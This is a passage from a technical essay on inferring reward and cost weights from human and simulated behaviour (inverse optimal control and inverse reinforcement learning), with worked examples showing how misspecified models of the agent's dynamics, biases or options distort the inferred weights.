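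Berret and colleagues tried two measures of error. One combined errors in the path's position and curvature, while the other gave the most weight to errors in features that a person repeated reliably. Their main conclusion held under both, but they say researchers haven't settled which measure to use.

### Fast methods and small errors

The two-level search often takes several days, according to *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Many researchers have instead used inverse KKT, named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions that an optimal movement must satisfy. In the best movement, no small change allowed by the body and the task can reduce the weighted cost. Inverse KKT treats the recorded movement as optimal and finds the weights that come closest to satisfying this condition. The equations are linear in the weights,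 so a computer can solve them almost at once.

Recorded movements contain noise, and costs based on acceleration or jerk amplify it. A smooth 50 cm reach that takes 0.7 seconds has a peak jerk of about 90 m/s³. A 1 mm wobble at 10 cycles per second has a peak jerk of about 250 m/s³, although it would barely show in a plot of the path.

Bečanović and colleagues cite work in which a tiny amount of noise led inverse KKT to completely different weights. They also cite proofs that the method is statistically inconsistent with noisy data, meaning that more data need not bring the estimate closer to the truth. They note that researchers rarely use the recovered weights to calculate a new movement and compare it with the recorded one, a check that could expose the error.

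Their own method searches for the weights and the movement together, requiring the fitted movement, rather than the recorded one, to satisfy the conditions for an optimum. In simulated reaching, it gave results equivalent to those of the two-level search, ran 15 times faster and tolerated very large amounts of noise. The simulations used the right costs and the right arm, so they tested robustness to noise but not to a wrong model.

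### An analyst with the wrong arm

An analyst also needs to know how the limb responds to control. Let x be the hand's distance from its target and u the control, with

dx/dt = ax + u

If a is positive, the hand drifts away from the target unless the agent acts. The agent minimises the total of qx² + ru² over an unlimited future, so q/r says how much it cares about accuracy compared with effort. Its best control is u = −Kx, where K = p/r and p is the positive solution of the Riccati equation

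q + 2ap − p²/r = 0

Dividing by r and replacing p/r with K gives

q/r = K² − 2aK

Suppose the analyst measures K = 2 exactly. If the true a is 0, the true ratio is 4. But if she believes that a is 0.5, she infers a ratio of 4 − 2 = 2. She thinks the agent needs some of its control just to stop the hand drifting away, so she infers that it cares less about accuracy than it does. If she then programmed a robot with a = 0 to minimise the inferred cost, it would use K = 1.41 and correct its errors about 30% more slowly than the agent did.

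More measurements of K wouldn't help. If she believed a was 1, she would conclude that the agent didn't care about accuracy at all. If she believed a was any higher, she would get a negative q, which should at least make her suspicious.

The error also depends on what she measures. Suppose she only films the hand. It approaches the target at a rate of K − a = 2, so with a = 0.5 she infers K = 2.5 and a ratio of 6.25 − 2.5 = 3.75. The same mistake about the limb now throws the ratio off by only 6% instead of 50%, because the errors in a and K nearly cancel. With records of both the hand and the control, she could calculate a instead of guessing it.

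Studies of real movement usually have to calculate the torques from a model of the limb. Berret and colleagues tested one part of their model, how the muscles respond, and found that changing it made little difference to most of the predicted paths. Predictions from the effort cost were the most sensitive to the change.

### Different costs, same feedback

With one state and one control, an analyst who knows a and has measured K can recover q and r up to a common scale factor. In higher dimensions, q and r become matrices Q and R, and even perfect knowledge of the limb may not be enough to do this. Suppose two joints move independently and each follows the equations above. The analyst can work out q/r for each joint, but doubling both q and r for the first joint doesn't change its movement, so she can't tell whether the agent cares more about the first joint or the second.

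In *Inverse Problems for Costs and Controls in LQG MFGs*, Lambrecht and Laurière (2026) give general conditions under which different cost matrices produce the same trajectories in large populations of interacting agents. They also show that the strength of the controls is confounded with their cost. In one dimension, doubling the effect of the control u and quadrupling its cost weight r leaves the trajectory unchanged, so strong muscles whose use is penalised heavily can produce the same movement as weak muscles whose use is penalised lightly.

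The costs can be ambiguous even with a single control. Let a mass have position p and velocity v, and let the control u be its acceleration. Both of these costs make u = −p − 2v the best control:

p² + 2v² + u²
p² + 2pv + 2v² + u²

The extra term, 2pv, is the rate of change of p². For a movement that ends at p = 0, adding it is potential shaping in continuous time, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice.

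*Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) shows that the Qs that explain the same feedback differ only along directions set by the dynamics. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) proves that any stabilising feedback is optimal for infinitely many quadratic costs if the cost can include products of states and controls. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) adds that if the controls can't influence some part of the state, Q may not be unique even when the analyst knows R and the cost of the final state.

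A two-joint arm has four states (two angles and two velocities) and two torques, so Q has 10 distinct entries and R has 3. Fixing the scale leaves 12 unknowns, but the feedback supplies only 8 numbers. Most studies get a unique answer by assuming a short list of possible costs, just as leaving out pv gives a unique answer for the mass.

*Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (2026), which examines the case where the analyst doesn't know the dynamics, cites work showing that conditions at a deadline or additional observations of the control can also improve recovery.

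### Do the weights change during a jump?

So far the weights have stayed the same throughout the movement. Westermann, Lin and Kulić (2020), in *Inverse optimal control with time-varying objectives*, let them vary during jumps to a target. They recorded nearly 800 jumps by 22 people and applied inverse KKT to 0.2-second windows that slid along each jump. They started with 40 costs and kept 17, after several of the others received zero weight in early tests.

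The recovered weights followed a common pattern. Around takeoff, the largest weights were on the height of the body's centre of mass and its forward speed relative to the toes. During flight, the largest was on the forward speed of the toes. Just before landing, it was on the toes' vertical speed or the body's kinetic energy. After landing, the height of the centre of mass again had a large weight. This pattern could be read as jumpers pursuing one goal after another.

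The pattern depends partly on how the costs are scaled. Westermann and colleagues divided each cost by its range during the flight. When they instead used its range during the takeoff, the landing or the whole jump, a single cost typically received almost all the weight. They attribute this to a lack of suitable data for the flight when those other ranges are used.

Physics could also change the recovered weights. A jumper in the air can't alter the path of the centre of mass, however much its height matters for the landing. A low weight on height during the flight might therefore only show that the jumper can't control it. Westermann and colleagues acknowledge that some costs may be impossible to observe during parts of the movement.

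Constant weights can also appear to change if the analyst ignores what comes after each window. In the one-dimensional example with a = 0, suppose the agent pays u² throughout and 4x² for its final distance from the target, but nothing for its distance along the way. With s seconds left, its best feedback is K = 4/(1 + 4s). An analyst who treats every window as part of an unlimited future infers q/r = K²:

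| Seconds left | K | Inferred q/r | True q/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.78 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 0 |

The agent seems to care more and more about accuracy, but its objective never changes. The researcher can avoid this mistake by fixing the start and end of each window and explaining only the path between them. The hand moves at a constant speed, as it would if the agent cared only about effort, so she would correctly infer that the weight on accuracy is zero.

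That remedy doesn't work if a cost is missing. Suppose the agent minimises x² + x⁴ + u², where x is the hand's distance from the target, and the analyst leaves out x⁴. In a short window, the remaining terms fit the movement best if the weight on x² is about 1 + 2x². The estimate falls from 3 when the hand is 1 unit from the target to almost 1 when it arrives.

An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by starting the movement at different distances from the target. The inferred weight should depend on the hand's distance from the target if a cost is missing, and on elapsed time if the objective really changes with time. This test is harder to apply to jumps, because the body's position and the phase of the jump change together.

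*Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses seven candidate costs and allows their weights to change between phases, even in a simple reach. This flexibility makes a good fit less informative, since five phases, for example, would require 35 weights instead of seven. Berret and colleagues warn that a theory that lets the nervous system combine costs differently for every task might explain almost any result and be impossible to refute.

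The jumping results still describe how techniques differ. A clustering algorithm found four groups of weight patterns, and most people's jumps fell mainly into one group. But a consistent error can also produce consistent patterns. Researchers could check this by simulating a jumper with constant weights, then recovering those weights with the same sliding windows but with one of the jumper's costs left off the list. If the recovered weights changed as they do in the human data, researchers would not need to assume that people change their objective in mid-jump.

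## Simulated agents with planted biases

Nobody knows the true objective weights behind a human reach or jump, so researchers who study movement can't check whether the weights they recover are right. They can check with a simulated agent, because they choose its reward, plant a known bias in its planning and then try to recover the reward from its behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* that they used simulated agents instead of people because an experimenter can't choose a person's biases, and could learn the person's true reward only by relying on the same kind of assumptions she wants to test.

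### Eight ways to plan badly

One way to solve a Markov decision process is to guess a value for each state and then improve the guesses by repeating the Bellman update:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

An agent acts optimally if it repeats the update until the values settle and then takes the best action in each state. Chan and colleagues build eight kinds of irrational agent by changing one part of the update at a time:

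| Bias | What changes |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | An average that favours better actions replaces the maximum, and the agent chooses by the Boltzmann rule |
| Illusion of control | The agent treats likely outcomes as more certain than they are, or less certain at the opposite setting |
| Optimism or pessimism | The agent overestimates the probability of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
| Prospect bias | Large gains and losses count for less than their size, and losses may count for more than gains |
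| Extremal | The agent cares about the best moment of a run instead of the total |
| Myopic discounting | The discount factor is too low |
| Myopic value iteration | The agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores everything later |
| Hyperbolic discounting | The agent discounts steeply over the near future and gently over the far future |

The first tests of these agents used 20 randomly generated problems with 10 states and two actions. Three of the states gave rewards, and each reward could take four values, which made 64 possible reward functions. The observer started by treating all 64 as equally likely, watched the agent for up to 30 steps and updated the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

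The measure of success was the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the observer finally gives to the true reward. It is zero if she is certain of the true reward. An observer who never watches the agent scores log 64, or 4.16. The loss has no upper limit, so an observer who becomes confident of the wrong reward can score worse than one who learnt nothing.

When the observer used a default model that treated biased agents as Boltzmann agents with β = 10, the damage was much greater than the differences between the biases when she modelled each one correctly. In some cases she would have done better to keep her prior. Chan and colleagues found that the default model also did great harm in a simulated driving task.

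In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength still did much better than one who used the Boltzmann model. The same was true when the agent planned a fixed number of steps ahead and the observer assumed it had a low discount factor, or the reverse. These results are encouraging, but they come from small problems and don't establish that a slightly wrong model always gives only slightly wrong weights.

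### A short-sighted agent misread as far-sighted

Chan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a five-by-five grid of slippery ice. The grid contains holes, which carry a penalty of 10, and two prizes, each worth between 0 and 4. In their example, the agent plans at most four steps ahead. It walks to the nearby prize at the bottom of the grid because the prize at the top is too far away for it to consider. A Boltzmann agent would do the same only if the bottom prize were worth nearly as much as the top one, or more.

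A simplified version without holes, slips or discounting shows how large the error can be. The agent makes a single choice between the top and bottom prizes. Each is worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the observer considers all 25 combinations equally likely. The short-sighted agent goes to the bottom prize if it is worth anything, and otherwise chooses either prize with equal probability. The top prize is actually worth 4 and the bottom one 1, so the agent goes to the bottom.

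An observer who assumes a Boltzmann agent with β = 10 calculates the probability of this choice as

1 / (1 + exp(10 × (top − bottom)))

This is almost 1 for the ten combinations in which the bottom prize is worth more, one half for the five ties and almost zero for the rest. She therefore concludes that the bottom prize is worth more with probability 80% and that the two are equal with probability 20%. She gives the true combination a probability of less than one in a hundred trillion. Her log loss is 32.5, but it would have been 3.2 if she had never seen the agent.

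An observer who knows that the agent is short-sighted learns very little. Her probability that the bottom prize is worth something rises from 80% to 89%, and her beliefs about the top prize don't change. The log loss, averaged over all 25 combinations, is 8.7 with the Boltzmann model and 3.0 with the correct model.

The journey wouldn't make the first observer suspicious, because the rewards she now believes in predict it with near certainty. If the agent makes the same journey every day, she will become even more certain that the top prize isn't the better one. If she then has to choose a prize for the agent, she will give it the one worth 1.

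### When a bias reveals the reward

Chan and colleagues found, surprisingly, that biased agents could be easier to learn from than optimal ones if the observer knew the bias. With 30 steps of behaviour, seven of the eight biases, all except prospect bias, led to a lower log loss than optimal behaviour when each was at its best setting. Many other settings made inference worse, especially the extreme ones. Fairly strong optimism gave the best results, followed by treating all the possible outcomes of an action as almost equally likely.

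An observer learns little about rewards from optimal behaviour if the same action is best under many of them. Suppose the observer wants to know whether the prizes on the icy grid are worth 4 and 1 or 4 and 0. In Chan and colleagues' example, an optimal agent takes a detour around a hole to reach the larger prize in both cases. An agent that plans five steps ahead goes for the smaller prize when it is worth 1 but not when it is worth 0, so the observer can tell the two cases apart by its route.

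Chan and colleagues prove that a biased agent's policy can fully identify the reward when an optimal agent's policy gives no information about it. Their proof for Boltzmann agents uses a single state with two actions. The first action gives a reward of θ, a whole number from 1 to N, and the second gives no reward. An optimal agent always takes the first action, whatever θ is. A Boltzmann agent takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ, so an observer who knows β and the exact policy can work out the reward.

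As in the corridor, the observer learns from the agent's mistakes, which can be rare. With β = 1, the agent takes the worse action 0.67% of the time if θ is 5 and 0.25% if θ is 6. The observer would need about 1,500 choices for the expected gap between these two rates to reach two standard errors.

The driving task involves a car that wants to merge into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars are travelling, while keeping up its speed. The driver plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. In one test, the observer knows the driver's planning horizon and all its weights except the weight on speed, which has four possible values. Chan and colleagues also tried a faster method that estimates the weights directly:

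| Steps planned ahead | Log loss (1.39 without watching) | Similarity of estimated and true weights (1 is perfect) | Return from the estimated weights (1 is the best possible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 1.38 | 0.35 | 0.86 |

A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight on speed, so the observer learns almost nothing about that weight. Drivers who plan fewer steps ahead leave the road to overtake if they care enough about speed. When the driver plans three steps ahead, the observer's log loss falls by about log 2, the same as from ruling out two of the four possible weights.

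The estimates in the third column are less impressive than they look, because Chan and colleagues started the search from the true weights to keep it from getting stuck. The last column shows that a car using the weights estimated with a horizon of 7 still earns most of the available return in the same merging task, even though those weights barely resemble the true ones.

Chan and colleagues suggest that people could be trained to act irrationally, for example short-sightedly, when demonstrating a task to a robot. I am sceptical, because the robot would have to know exactly how each person puts that training into practice. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that benefiting from irrationality requires a precise model of it, and that their paper offers an analysis, not a practical algorithm. An observer who doesn't know the type of bias would have to learn it from behaviour, along with the objective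 weights.

### Giving in to temptation

Some biases make an agent abandon its plans. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) study agents that discount hyperbolically, multiplying the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd). Such an agent may prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day comes, it takes the $100 instead of waiting for the $110.

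The agent's behaviour also depends on whether it predicts that its preferences will change. A naive agent assumes that its later self will value the options as it does now, while a sophisticated agent predicts its later choices correctly. In Evans and colleagues' example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Beth has similar preferences but takes a longer route to the cafe to avoid the shop.

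This example uses k = 1 and invented distances to show what an observer can learn from these walks. One doughnut shop is four steps from the start. The shortest route to the cafe takes seven steps and passes a second, identical doughnut shop after five. A doughnut has value D, and a meal at the cafe has value V.

At the start, Alice compares V/8 with D/5, the value of going to the nearer doughnut shop. She heads for the cafe, so V must be more than 1.6D. At the door of the second shop the cafe is still two steps away, so she compares V/3 with D. She goes in, so V must be less than 3D. An observer who knows that Alice is naive can therefore conclude that she values the cafe between 1.6 and 3 times as much as the doughnut she ate.

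Suppose Beth's detour takes eight steps. She prefers V/9 to D/5, so V is more than 1.8D. It must also be less than 3D, because otherwise she could have walked past the second shop without going in.

An observer who assumes consistent discounting has to attribute Alice's walk to noise. If Alice wanted a doughnut, she should have gone to the nearer shop, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking. This assumption matters more when the observer sees several walks. Evans and colleagues gave their model, which allows for time inconsistency, three episodes in which an agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the cafe once, after a detour like Beth's. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the cafe. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and attributed the trip to the cafe to noise.

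Evans and colleagues had no planted reward to check the 0.59 against, so they compared it with people's judgements. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe. The reported margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this is only weak evidence that most people agree with the model. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard than human judgement.

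False beliefs can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a noodle shop on Beth's longer route is closed. She may have gone that way for noodles, not knowing the shop was closed, and then settled for the cafe. When people didn't know what the agent believed, they explained both walks by false beliefs or by an ordinary preference more often than by temptation. Those explanations also scored higher under the model, because temptation produces these walks only if the values of the cafe and the doughnut lie in a narrow range.

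Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted values as the agent's real preferences. This is reasonable for someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit, one of their examples. But it is a judgement about which of Alice's conflicting choices should count, and observing her walk can't show whether that judgement is right.

### Options the agent never had

The observer may understand how the agent chooses but be wrong about which options it considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that thinks she also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

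Freedman and colleagues classify such mistakes by how the robot's list of options differs from the person's, and by whether the person had the best option on either list. They leave out cases in which she picks something that isn't on the robot's list, since the robot would then know that its list is wrong. For each of the five remaining types, they simulated 24 cases in grids with patches of lava. The person demonstrated the best path on her list, and the robot inferred her weights as if she followed the Boltzmann rule. Regret is how much return the robot loses by using its own list instead of hers:

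| The robot's mistake | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It leaves out some of her options | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| It adds options she didn't have | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| It does both | Yes | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| It adds options she didn't have | No | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| It does both | No | 2.06 | 6.38 |

The median regret was zero for every type, so the mistake often didn't change what the robot did. When the person's options included the best one, the average regret was also close to zero. If the robot adds an inferior path that she never thought of, it wrongly infers that she rejected it, but she would have rejected it anyway.

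Freedman and colleagues prove that if the person would pick the same path from either list, swapping the lists swaps the correct belief with the mistaken one and reverses the sign of the regret. The first two rows are therefore exact opposites, and the average regret is zero if each pair of lists is equally likely to occur in either order. The regrets may not cancel if the robot always errs in the same direction.

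The last row is much worse because the option the person chose can be the worst on the robot's list. In an invented example, a person can walk home past three puddles or four, and she takes the path with three. The robot's list instead contains paths with one, two and three puddles. The robot starts by treating weights of −1 and +1 per puddle as equally likely, and it assumes β = 1. The correct list would give odds of 2.7 to 1 that she dislikes puddles, but the robot's list gives odds of 7.4 to 1 that she likes them.

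Freedman and colleagues found the same reversal in the lava grids, where a robot inferred that a person wanted to walk through lava for as long as possible. The largest regret was 24.7. A few cases like this account for much of the average regret of 2.06, so the average is imprecise.

They suggest that a robot should err towards a longer list of options. In the puddle example, adding the path with four puddles to the robot's list reduces the odds that she likes puddles from 7.4:1 to 2.7:1, but the robot still wrongly infers that she probably likes them. A longer list can't make up for a good option that the person never had, as with the peanut buyer, whose robot had a longer list than she did.

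In another experiment, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people tend to assume a goal is where a task ends. The robot also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. Because of this extra path, the robot inferred the person's reward very inaccurately and had a regret of 0.67.

### Does a good fit reveal the right model?

An observer who suspects a bias might fit several models and keep the one that best predicts new choices. In a post about misspecification in IRL, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans warned against relying on this approach. They point out that machine learning is good for predicting what can be observed but less useful for inferring what can't, such as an agent's preferences.

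*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* tests fitted models on simulated participants who mix reward learning with a second rule. In one task, they choose among four options whose payoffs drift, and the second rule makes them repeat or avoid their last choice. In the other, they search a grid where nearby squares give similar rewards, and the second rule makes them stay close to their last position. Exactly how they choose is known, so the paper can test how well a fitted model predicts new choices. It can also swap in another participant's past rewards and test whether the model's predictions change as the simulated participant's choice probabilities would.

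The results for participants who use only rewards are as follows, with lower numbers better throughout:

| | Prediction loss, drifting payoffs | Error in response, drifting payoffs | Prediction loss, grid | Error in response, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.39 | 0.54 | 1.95 | 0.37 |
| Simple reward-learning model | 0.56 | 0.41 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| True process | 0.36 | 0 | 1.84 | 0 |

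With drifting payoffs, the language model predicts choices much better than the simple model but responds less accurately when the rewards change. On the grid, it does better at both. An observer couldn't have known from the prediction losses which case she was in.

A version of the language model that was never given the rewards still predicted choices with a loss of 0.48 when payoffs drifted, compared with 1.39 for random guessing. Reward was these participants' only objective, but their past choices already contain a lot of information about the rewards. A model can therefore predict the next choice well without using the rewards that drive it.

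A small pilot on the grid task tested whether fit can at least select the right type of model. The three candidates used only rewards, only the tendency to stay close, or both. Each model was fitted to six maps per participant and tested on two more, with 10 participants at each of seven weights on reward. At weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, a criterion that penalises extra parameters correctly selected the mixed model for all 10 participants. It wrongly selected the model without rewards for six of the 10 at a weight of 0.1, and the model with only rewards for eight at 0.9. Prediction on the two test maps didn't always select the true model either. When a component has a small weight, errors in its estimated parameters may harm predictions more than including it helps.

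A further problem with drifting payoffs was that several sets of parameters fitted exactly equally well for between 85% and 97% of participants, depending on the weight on reward. The simulated participants in this case take their favourite option 90% of the time, however narrowly they prefer it, and otherwise choose at random, so a small change in the weights often has no effect on their behaviour.

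### Foresight that changes with the situation

People probably don't plan the same number of steps ahead in every situation. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) try to build this variation into adversarial IRL in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. Their method, SC-AIRL, learns one reward for each participant and a set of policies that plan to different depths. It then learns how much weight to give each depth in each situation.

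The method was tested on 52 people who crossed a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. In episodes not used for training, it predicted 65% of actions at the crossing and 72% on the highway, compared with 55% and 63% for standard adversarial IRL. However, a model that copied people's actions without inferring any reward did best, with 69% and 79%.

SC-AIRL made better predictions than the standard method, but the two methods learned fairly similar rewards, with an average correlation of about 0.75 at the crossing and 0.86 on the highway. Rewards from two runs of SC-AIRL on the same person correlated at about 0.80 at the crossing and 0.87 on the highway, so changing the model of foresight affected the reward only slightly more than retraining did. The reward may be robust to the assumption about foresight, or both methods may share some other error. No one knows the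 participants' true rewards, and Kim and colleagues say that they don't treat the learned reward as an identifiable truth or transfer it to environments that work differently.

The researchers ran a parameter recovery test on planning depth. They simulated each participant from the fitted model, with as many episodes as the real person had played, and inferred the depths again from the simulated behaviour. At the crossing, they measured how much each simulated participant's planning depth changed near a vehicle. The ranking of participants by this recovered change had a correlation of 0.90 with the true ranking. But the policies for each depth stayed fixed, so the test covered only the last stage of the method and didn't show that the method can recover the reward.

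On the highway, the same measure was hard to reproduce even with real data. When Kim and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, the rankings of participants correlated at only 0.17 to 0.28.

The length of the last stage of training also affected what the method found at the crossing. One of its measures is how much a person's planning depth varies between situations, which Kim and colleagues compared with scores on an anxiety questionnaire:

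| Training of the last stage | Prediction loss on new episodes | Agreement between runs on depth variability | Correlation with anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped early | 1.50 | 0.26 | −0.08 |
| 500 steps | 1.58 | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| 10,000 steps | 2.20 | 0.58 | −0.34 |

The version that predicts best gives the least reproducible measure, and that measure has almost no link with anxiety. Kim and colleagues report the 500-step version, which they chose partly for how well its runs agreed. Their recovery test showed that the link with anxiety could arise even if people differed only in how often they used each depth overall.

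It is also somewhat unclear what "depth" means here. Each policy adds up rewards explicitly for a fixed number of steps and uses a learned estimate for everything after that. Kim and colleagues show that if the estimate were perfect, the expected training signal would be the same at every depth. A shallow policy in their model therefore still estimates the distant future, unlike Chan and colleagues' short-sighted agent, which ignores it.

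Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the method only on two simulated road tasks and that each round of training takes at least four times as much computing time as the standard method. They describe the inferred depth as a proxy for foresight and propose testing it by changing how far ahead a person can plan, for example with time pressure. This would come close to planting a bias in a real person. If the method works, the inferred depth should fall under time pressure while the inferred reward stays the same.

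## Do small errors in the model give small errors in the weights?

Chan and colleagues' observer often did much better when she knew the type of bias and was only wrong about its strength. Any model of a real agent will be at least slightly wrong, so it matters whether this result holds in general. Skalse and Abate think misspecification may be manageable if a mostly accurate model ensures a mostly accurate reward, but could be insurmountable in practice if a slight error in the model can make the reward very wrong. Two groups have proved theorems about this and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

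Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give the more hopeful answer in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although their first theorem is a negative result. Their analyst estimates the reward's parameters by maximum likelihood. They measure the error in her model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agent's real choice probabilities and the predicted ones, and the error in the reward by the squared Euclidean distance between the estimated and true parameters.

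### A bias built to fool the analyst

Suppose a driver chooses a speed a between 0 and 1. A cautious driver chooses a with probability density 2(1 − a), and a hasty one with density 2a. The analyst sees one trip at speed 0.9. The density at that speed is 0.2 for a cautious driver and 1.8 for a hasty one, so she concludes that the driver is hasty.

But this driver is cautious and has a quirk. In a window one millionth wide around 0.9, the density is 100 instead of 0.2. The quirk affects one trip in 10,000, and the divergence between the driver's behaviour and the analyst's model of a cautious driver is only about 0.0005. If the analyst had known about the quirk, the odds would have been 56 to 1 that the driver was cautious.

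Hong and colleagues prove that such a driver exists for any model, any finite set of observed actions and any limit on the divergence, as long as actions vary continuously. They place a window around every observed action, only under the true reward, and make the windows narrow enough to keep the divergence within the limit. They state that the squared error can exceed half the largest squared distance between any two candidate parameters. That can't be right for an estimate in the middle of the range, because on a scale from 0 to 1 its squared error is at most a quarter. The construction does support a bound of a quarter of the largest squared distance, and the error is still unlimited if the parameters are unlimited.

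The weakness of the result is that it fixes the data first and then constructs a driver to fit them. The quirky driver would almost never choose a speed in the window again. Even under the analyst's wrong model, each further trip would multiply the odds in favour of caution by about 2.7 on average, so the analyst would soon correct her mistake. Hong and colleagues think the construction is unlikely to matter in practice for similar reasons.

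### When a better model guarantees better weights

Their second theorem assumes that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the parameters. This means that, for some constant c above zero, the log-probability falls below its tangent at any point by at least c/2 times the squared distance from that point. The expected squared error is then at most 2/c times the divergence, averaged over the states the agent visits.

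With unlimited data, the argument takes only a few lines. Let D(w) again be the average divergence between the agent's behaviour and the model's prediction for weights w. Let w* be the true weights and w̃ the pseudo-true ones, which minimise D. If D curves upwards by at least c in every direction, then

D(w*) ≥ D(w̃) + (c/2) ‖w* − w̃‖²

Since D(w̃) can't be negative, ‖w* − w̃‖² ≤ 2D(w*)/c. If the analyst improves her model so that D(w*) falls, the largest possible error in the weights falls too.

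For a logit model with linear weights, the curvature is the information matrix from the delivery robot example, divided by the number of choices. The constant c is the information per choice in the worst-measured direction. Strong concavity therefore requires the choices to be informative about every weight, and a single menu is never enough when there are two weights. The argument above needs this curvature only on average over the data, but Hong and colleagues' assumption, read literally, requires it in every state separately, which would rule out the robot example. The argument also needs a limit on the size of the weights, because almost certain choices carry almost no information.

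The robot's errors show how much c matters. Here the weights are the coefficients a and b, whose true values are 0.6 and 0.4:

| What the model leaves out | D(w*) | c | Largest possible error | Actual error | Estimated energy weight (true value 0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses, good menus | 0.0018 | 0.115 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Collision risk, good menus | 0.0155 | 0.114 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
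| Collision risk, nearly parallel menus | 0.0150 | 0.0017 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 0.39 |

The model is about equally wrong in the last two rows, but the error in the weights is more than seven times larger with the nearly parallel menus. A small error in the model gives a small error in the weights only if the model error is small compared with c.

In sequential problems, the concavity can fail even with one parameter. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up from the centre is best when the parameter θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. An analyst who keeps seeing the agent go up could find two separate ranges of θ that fit well, and a slight change in the model could move her estimate from one to the other.

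They also bound the divergence for two particular biases. If the agent's discount factor is γ* and the analyst assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)]

This bound goes to zero as the gap between the discount factors closes, but it is very loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500, while even a model that treated all five actions as equally likely would have a divergence of at most 1.6. The bound for an agent with false beliefs about the environment has the same form, but with the largest error in the agent's transition probabilities in place of the gap and (1 − γ)² in the denominator.

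### Grids, moon landings and ten people

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship on three eight-by-four grids. The agent could head past patches of lava to a distant goal worth 3, or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. It moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time, and its true discount factor was 0.98. The analyst knew everything except the goal's value, and considered 64 candidates between 1 and 4. The simulated agents either underestimated how often they would slip or discounted the future too steeply. The divergence and the error in the goal's value both grew with the bias, but the error grew less than proportionally to the divergence.

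The next tests used Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, with 32 candidate values, and each dataset contained 10,000 observations. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines would accelerate the craft, and others had not finished learning the game. Again, small divergences coincided with small errors in the inferred position.

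Finally, ten people played a simplified version. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained one policy to imitate all ten and gave the analyst a series of models, each a mixture of near-optimal play and this imitation policy. The analyst located the pad more accurately as the imitation policy's share of the mixture increased.

These results are encouraging, but the tests were easy in two ways. Each had only one unknown parameter, so an error in the model could not distort the ratio between two weights, as it did for the robot. And the analyst's models of the human players improved by moving straight towards the policy that generated the data. Real modellers don't know that policy, and may correct one bias while leaving another that used to cancel it.

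### Which wrong models are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which wrong models do no harm whatever reward the agent has. As before, f is the analyst's model and g is the process that really turns rewards into behaviour. With unlimited data, she observes the policy g(R*) of an agent with reward R* and settles on a reward R that explains it, so that f(R) = g(R*). The model f is robust to misspecification with g if:

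- f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies that R₁ and R₂ are equivalent;
- f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies that R₁ and R₂ are equivalent;
- f can produce every policy that g can produce;
- f and g are not the same.

The condition that links f and g guarantees that the inferred reward is equivalent to the true one. The condition on f alone excludes models that give the right answer only because g happens not to produce the behaviour they would misinterpret.

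"Equivalent" can mean that two rewards have the same optimal policies, or that they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards give the same ranking exactly when some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number and redistribution turns one into the other. Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. The rewards for trying and for succeeding on the corridor's slippery floor differ in this way.

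They then find the exact conditions for each standard model:

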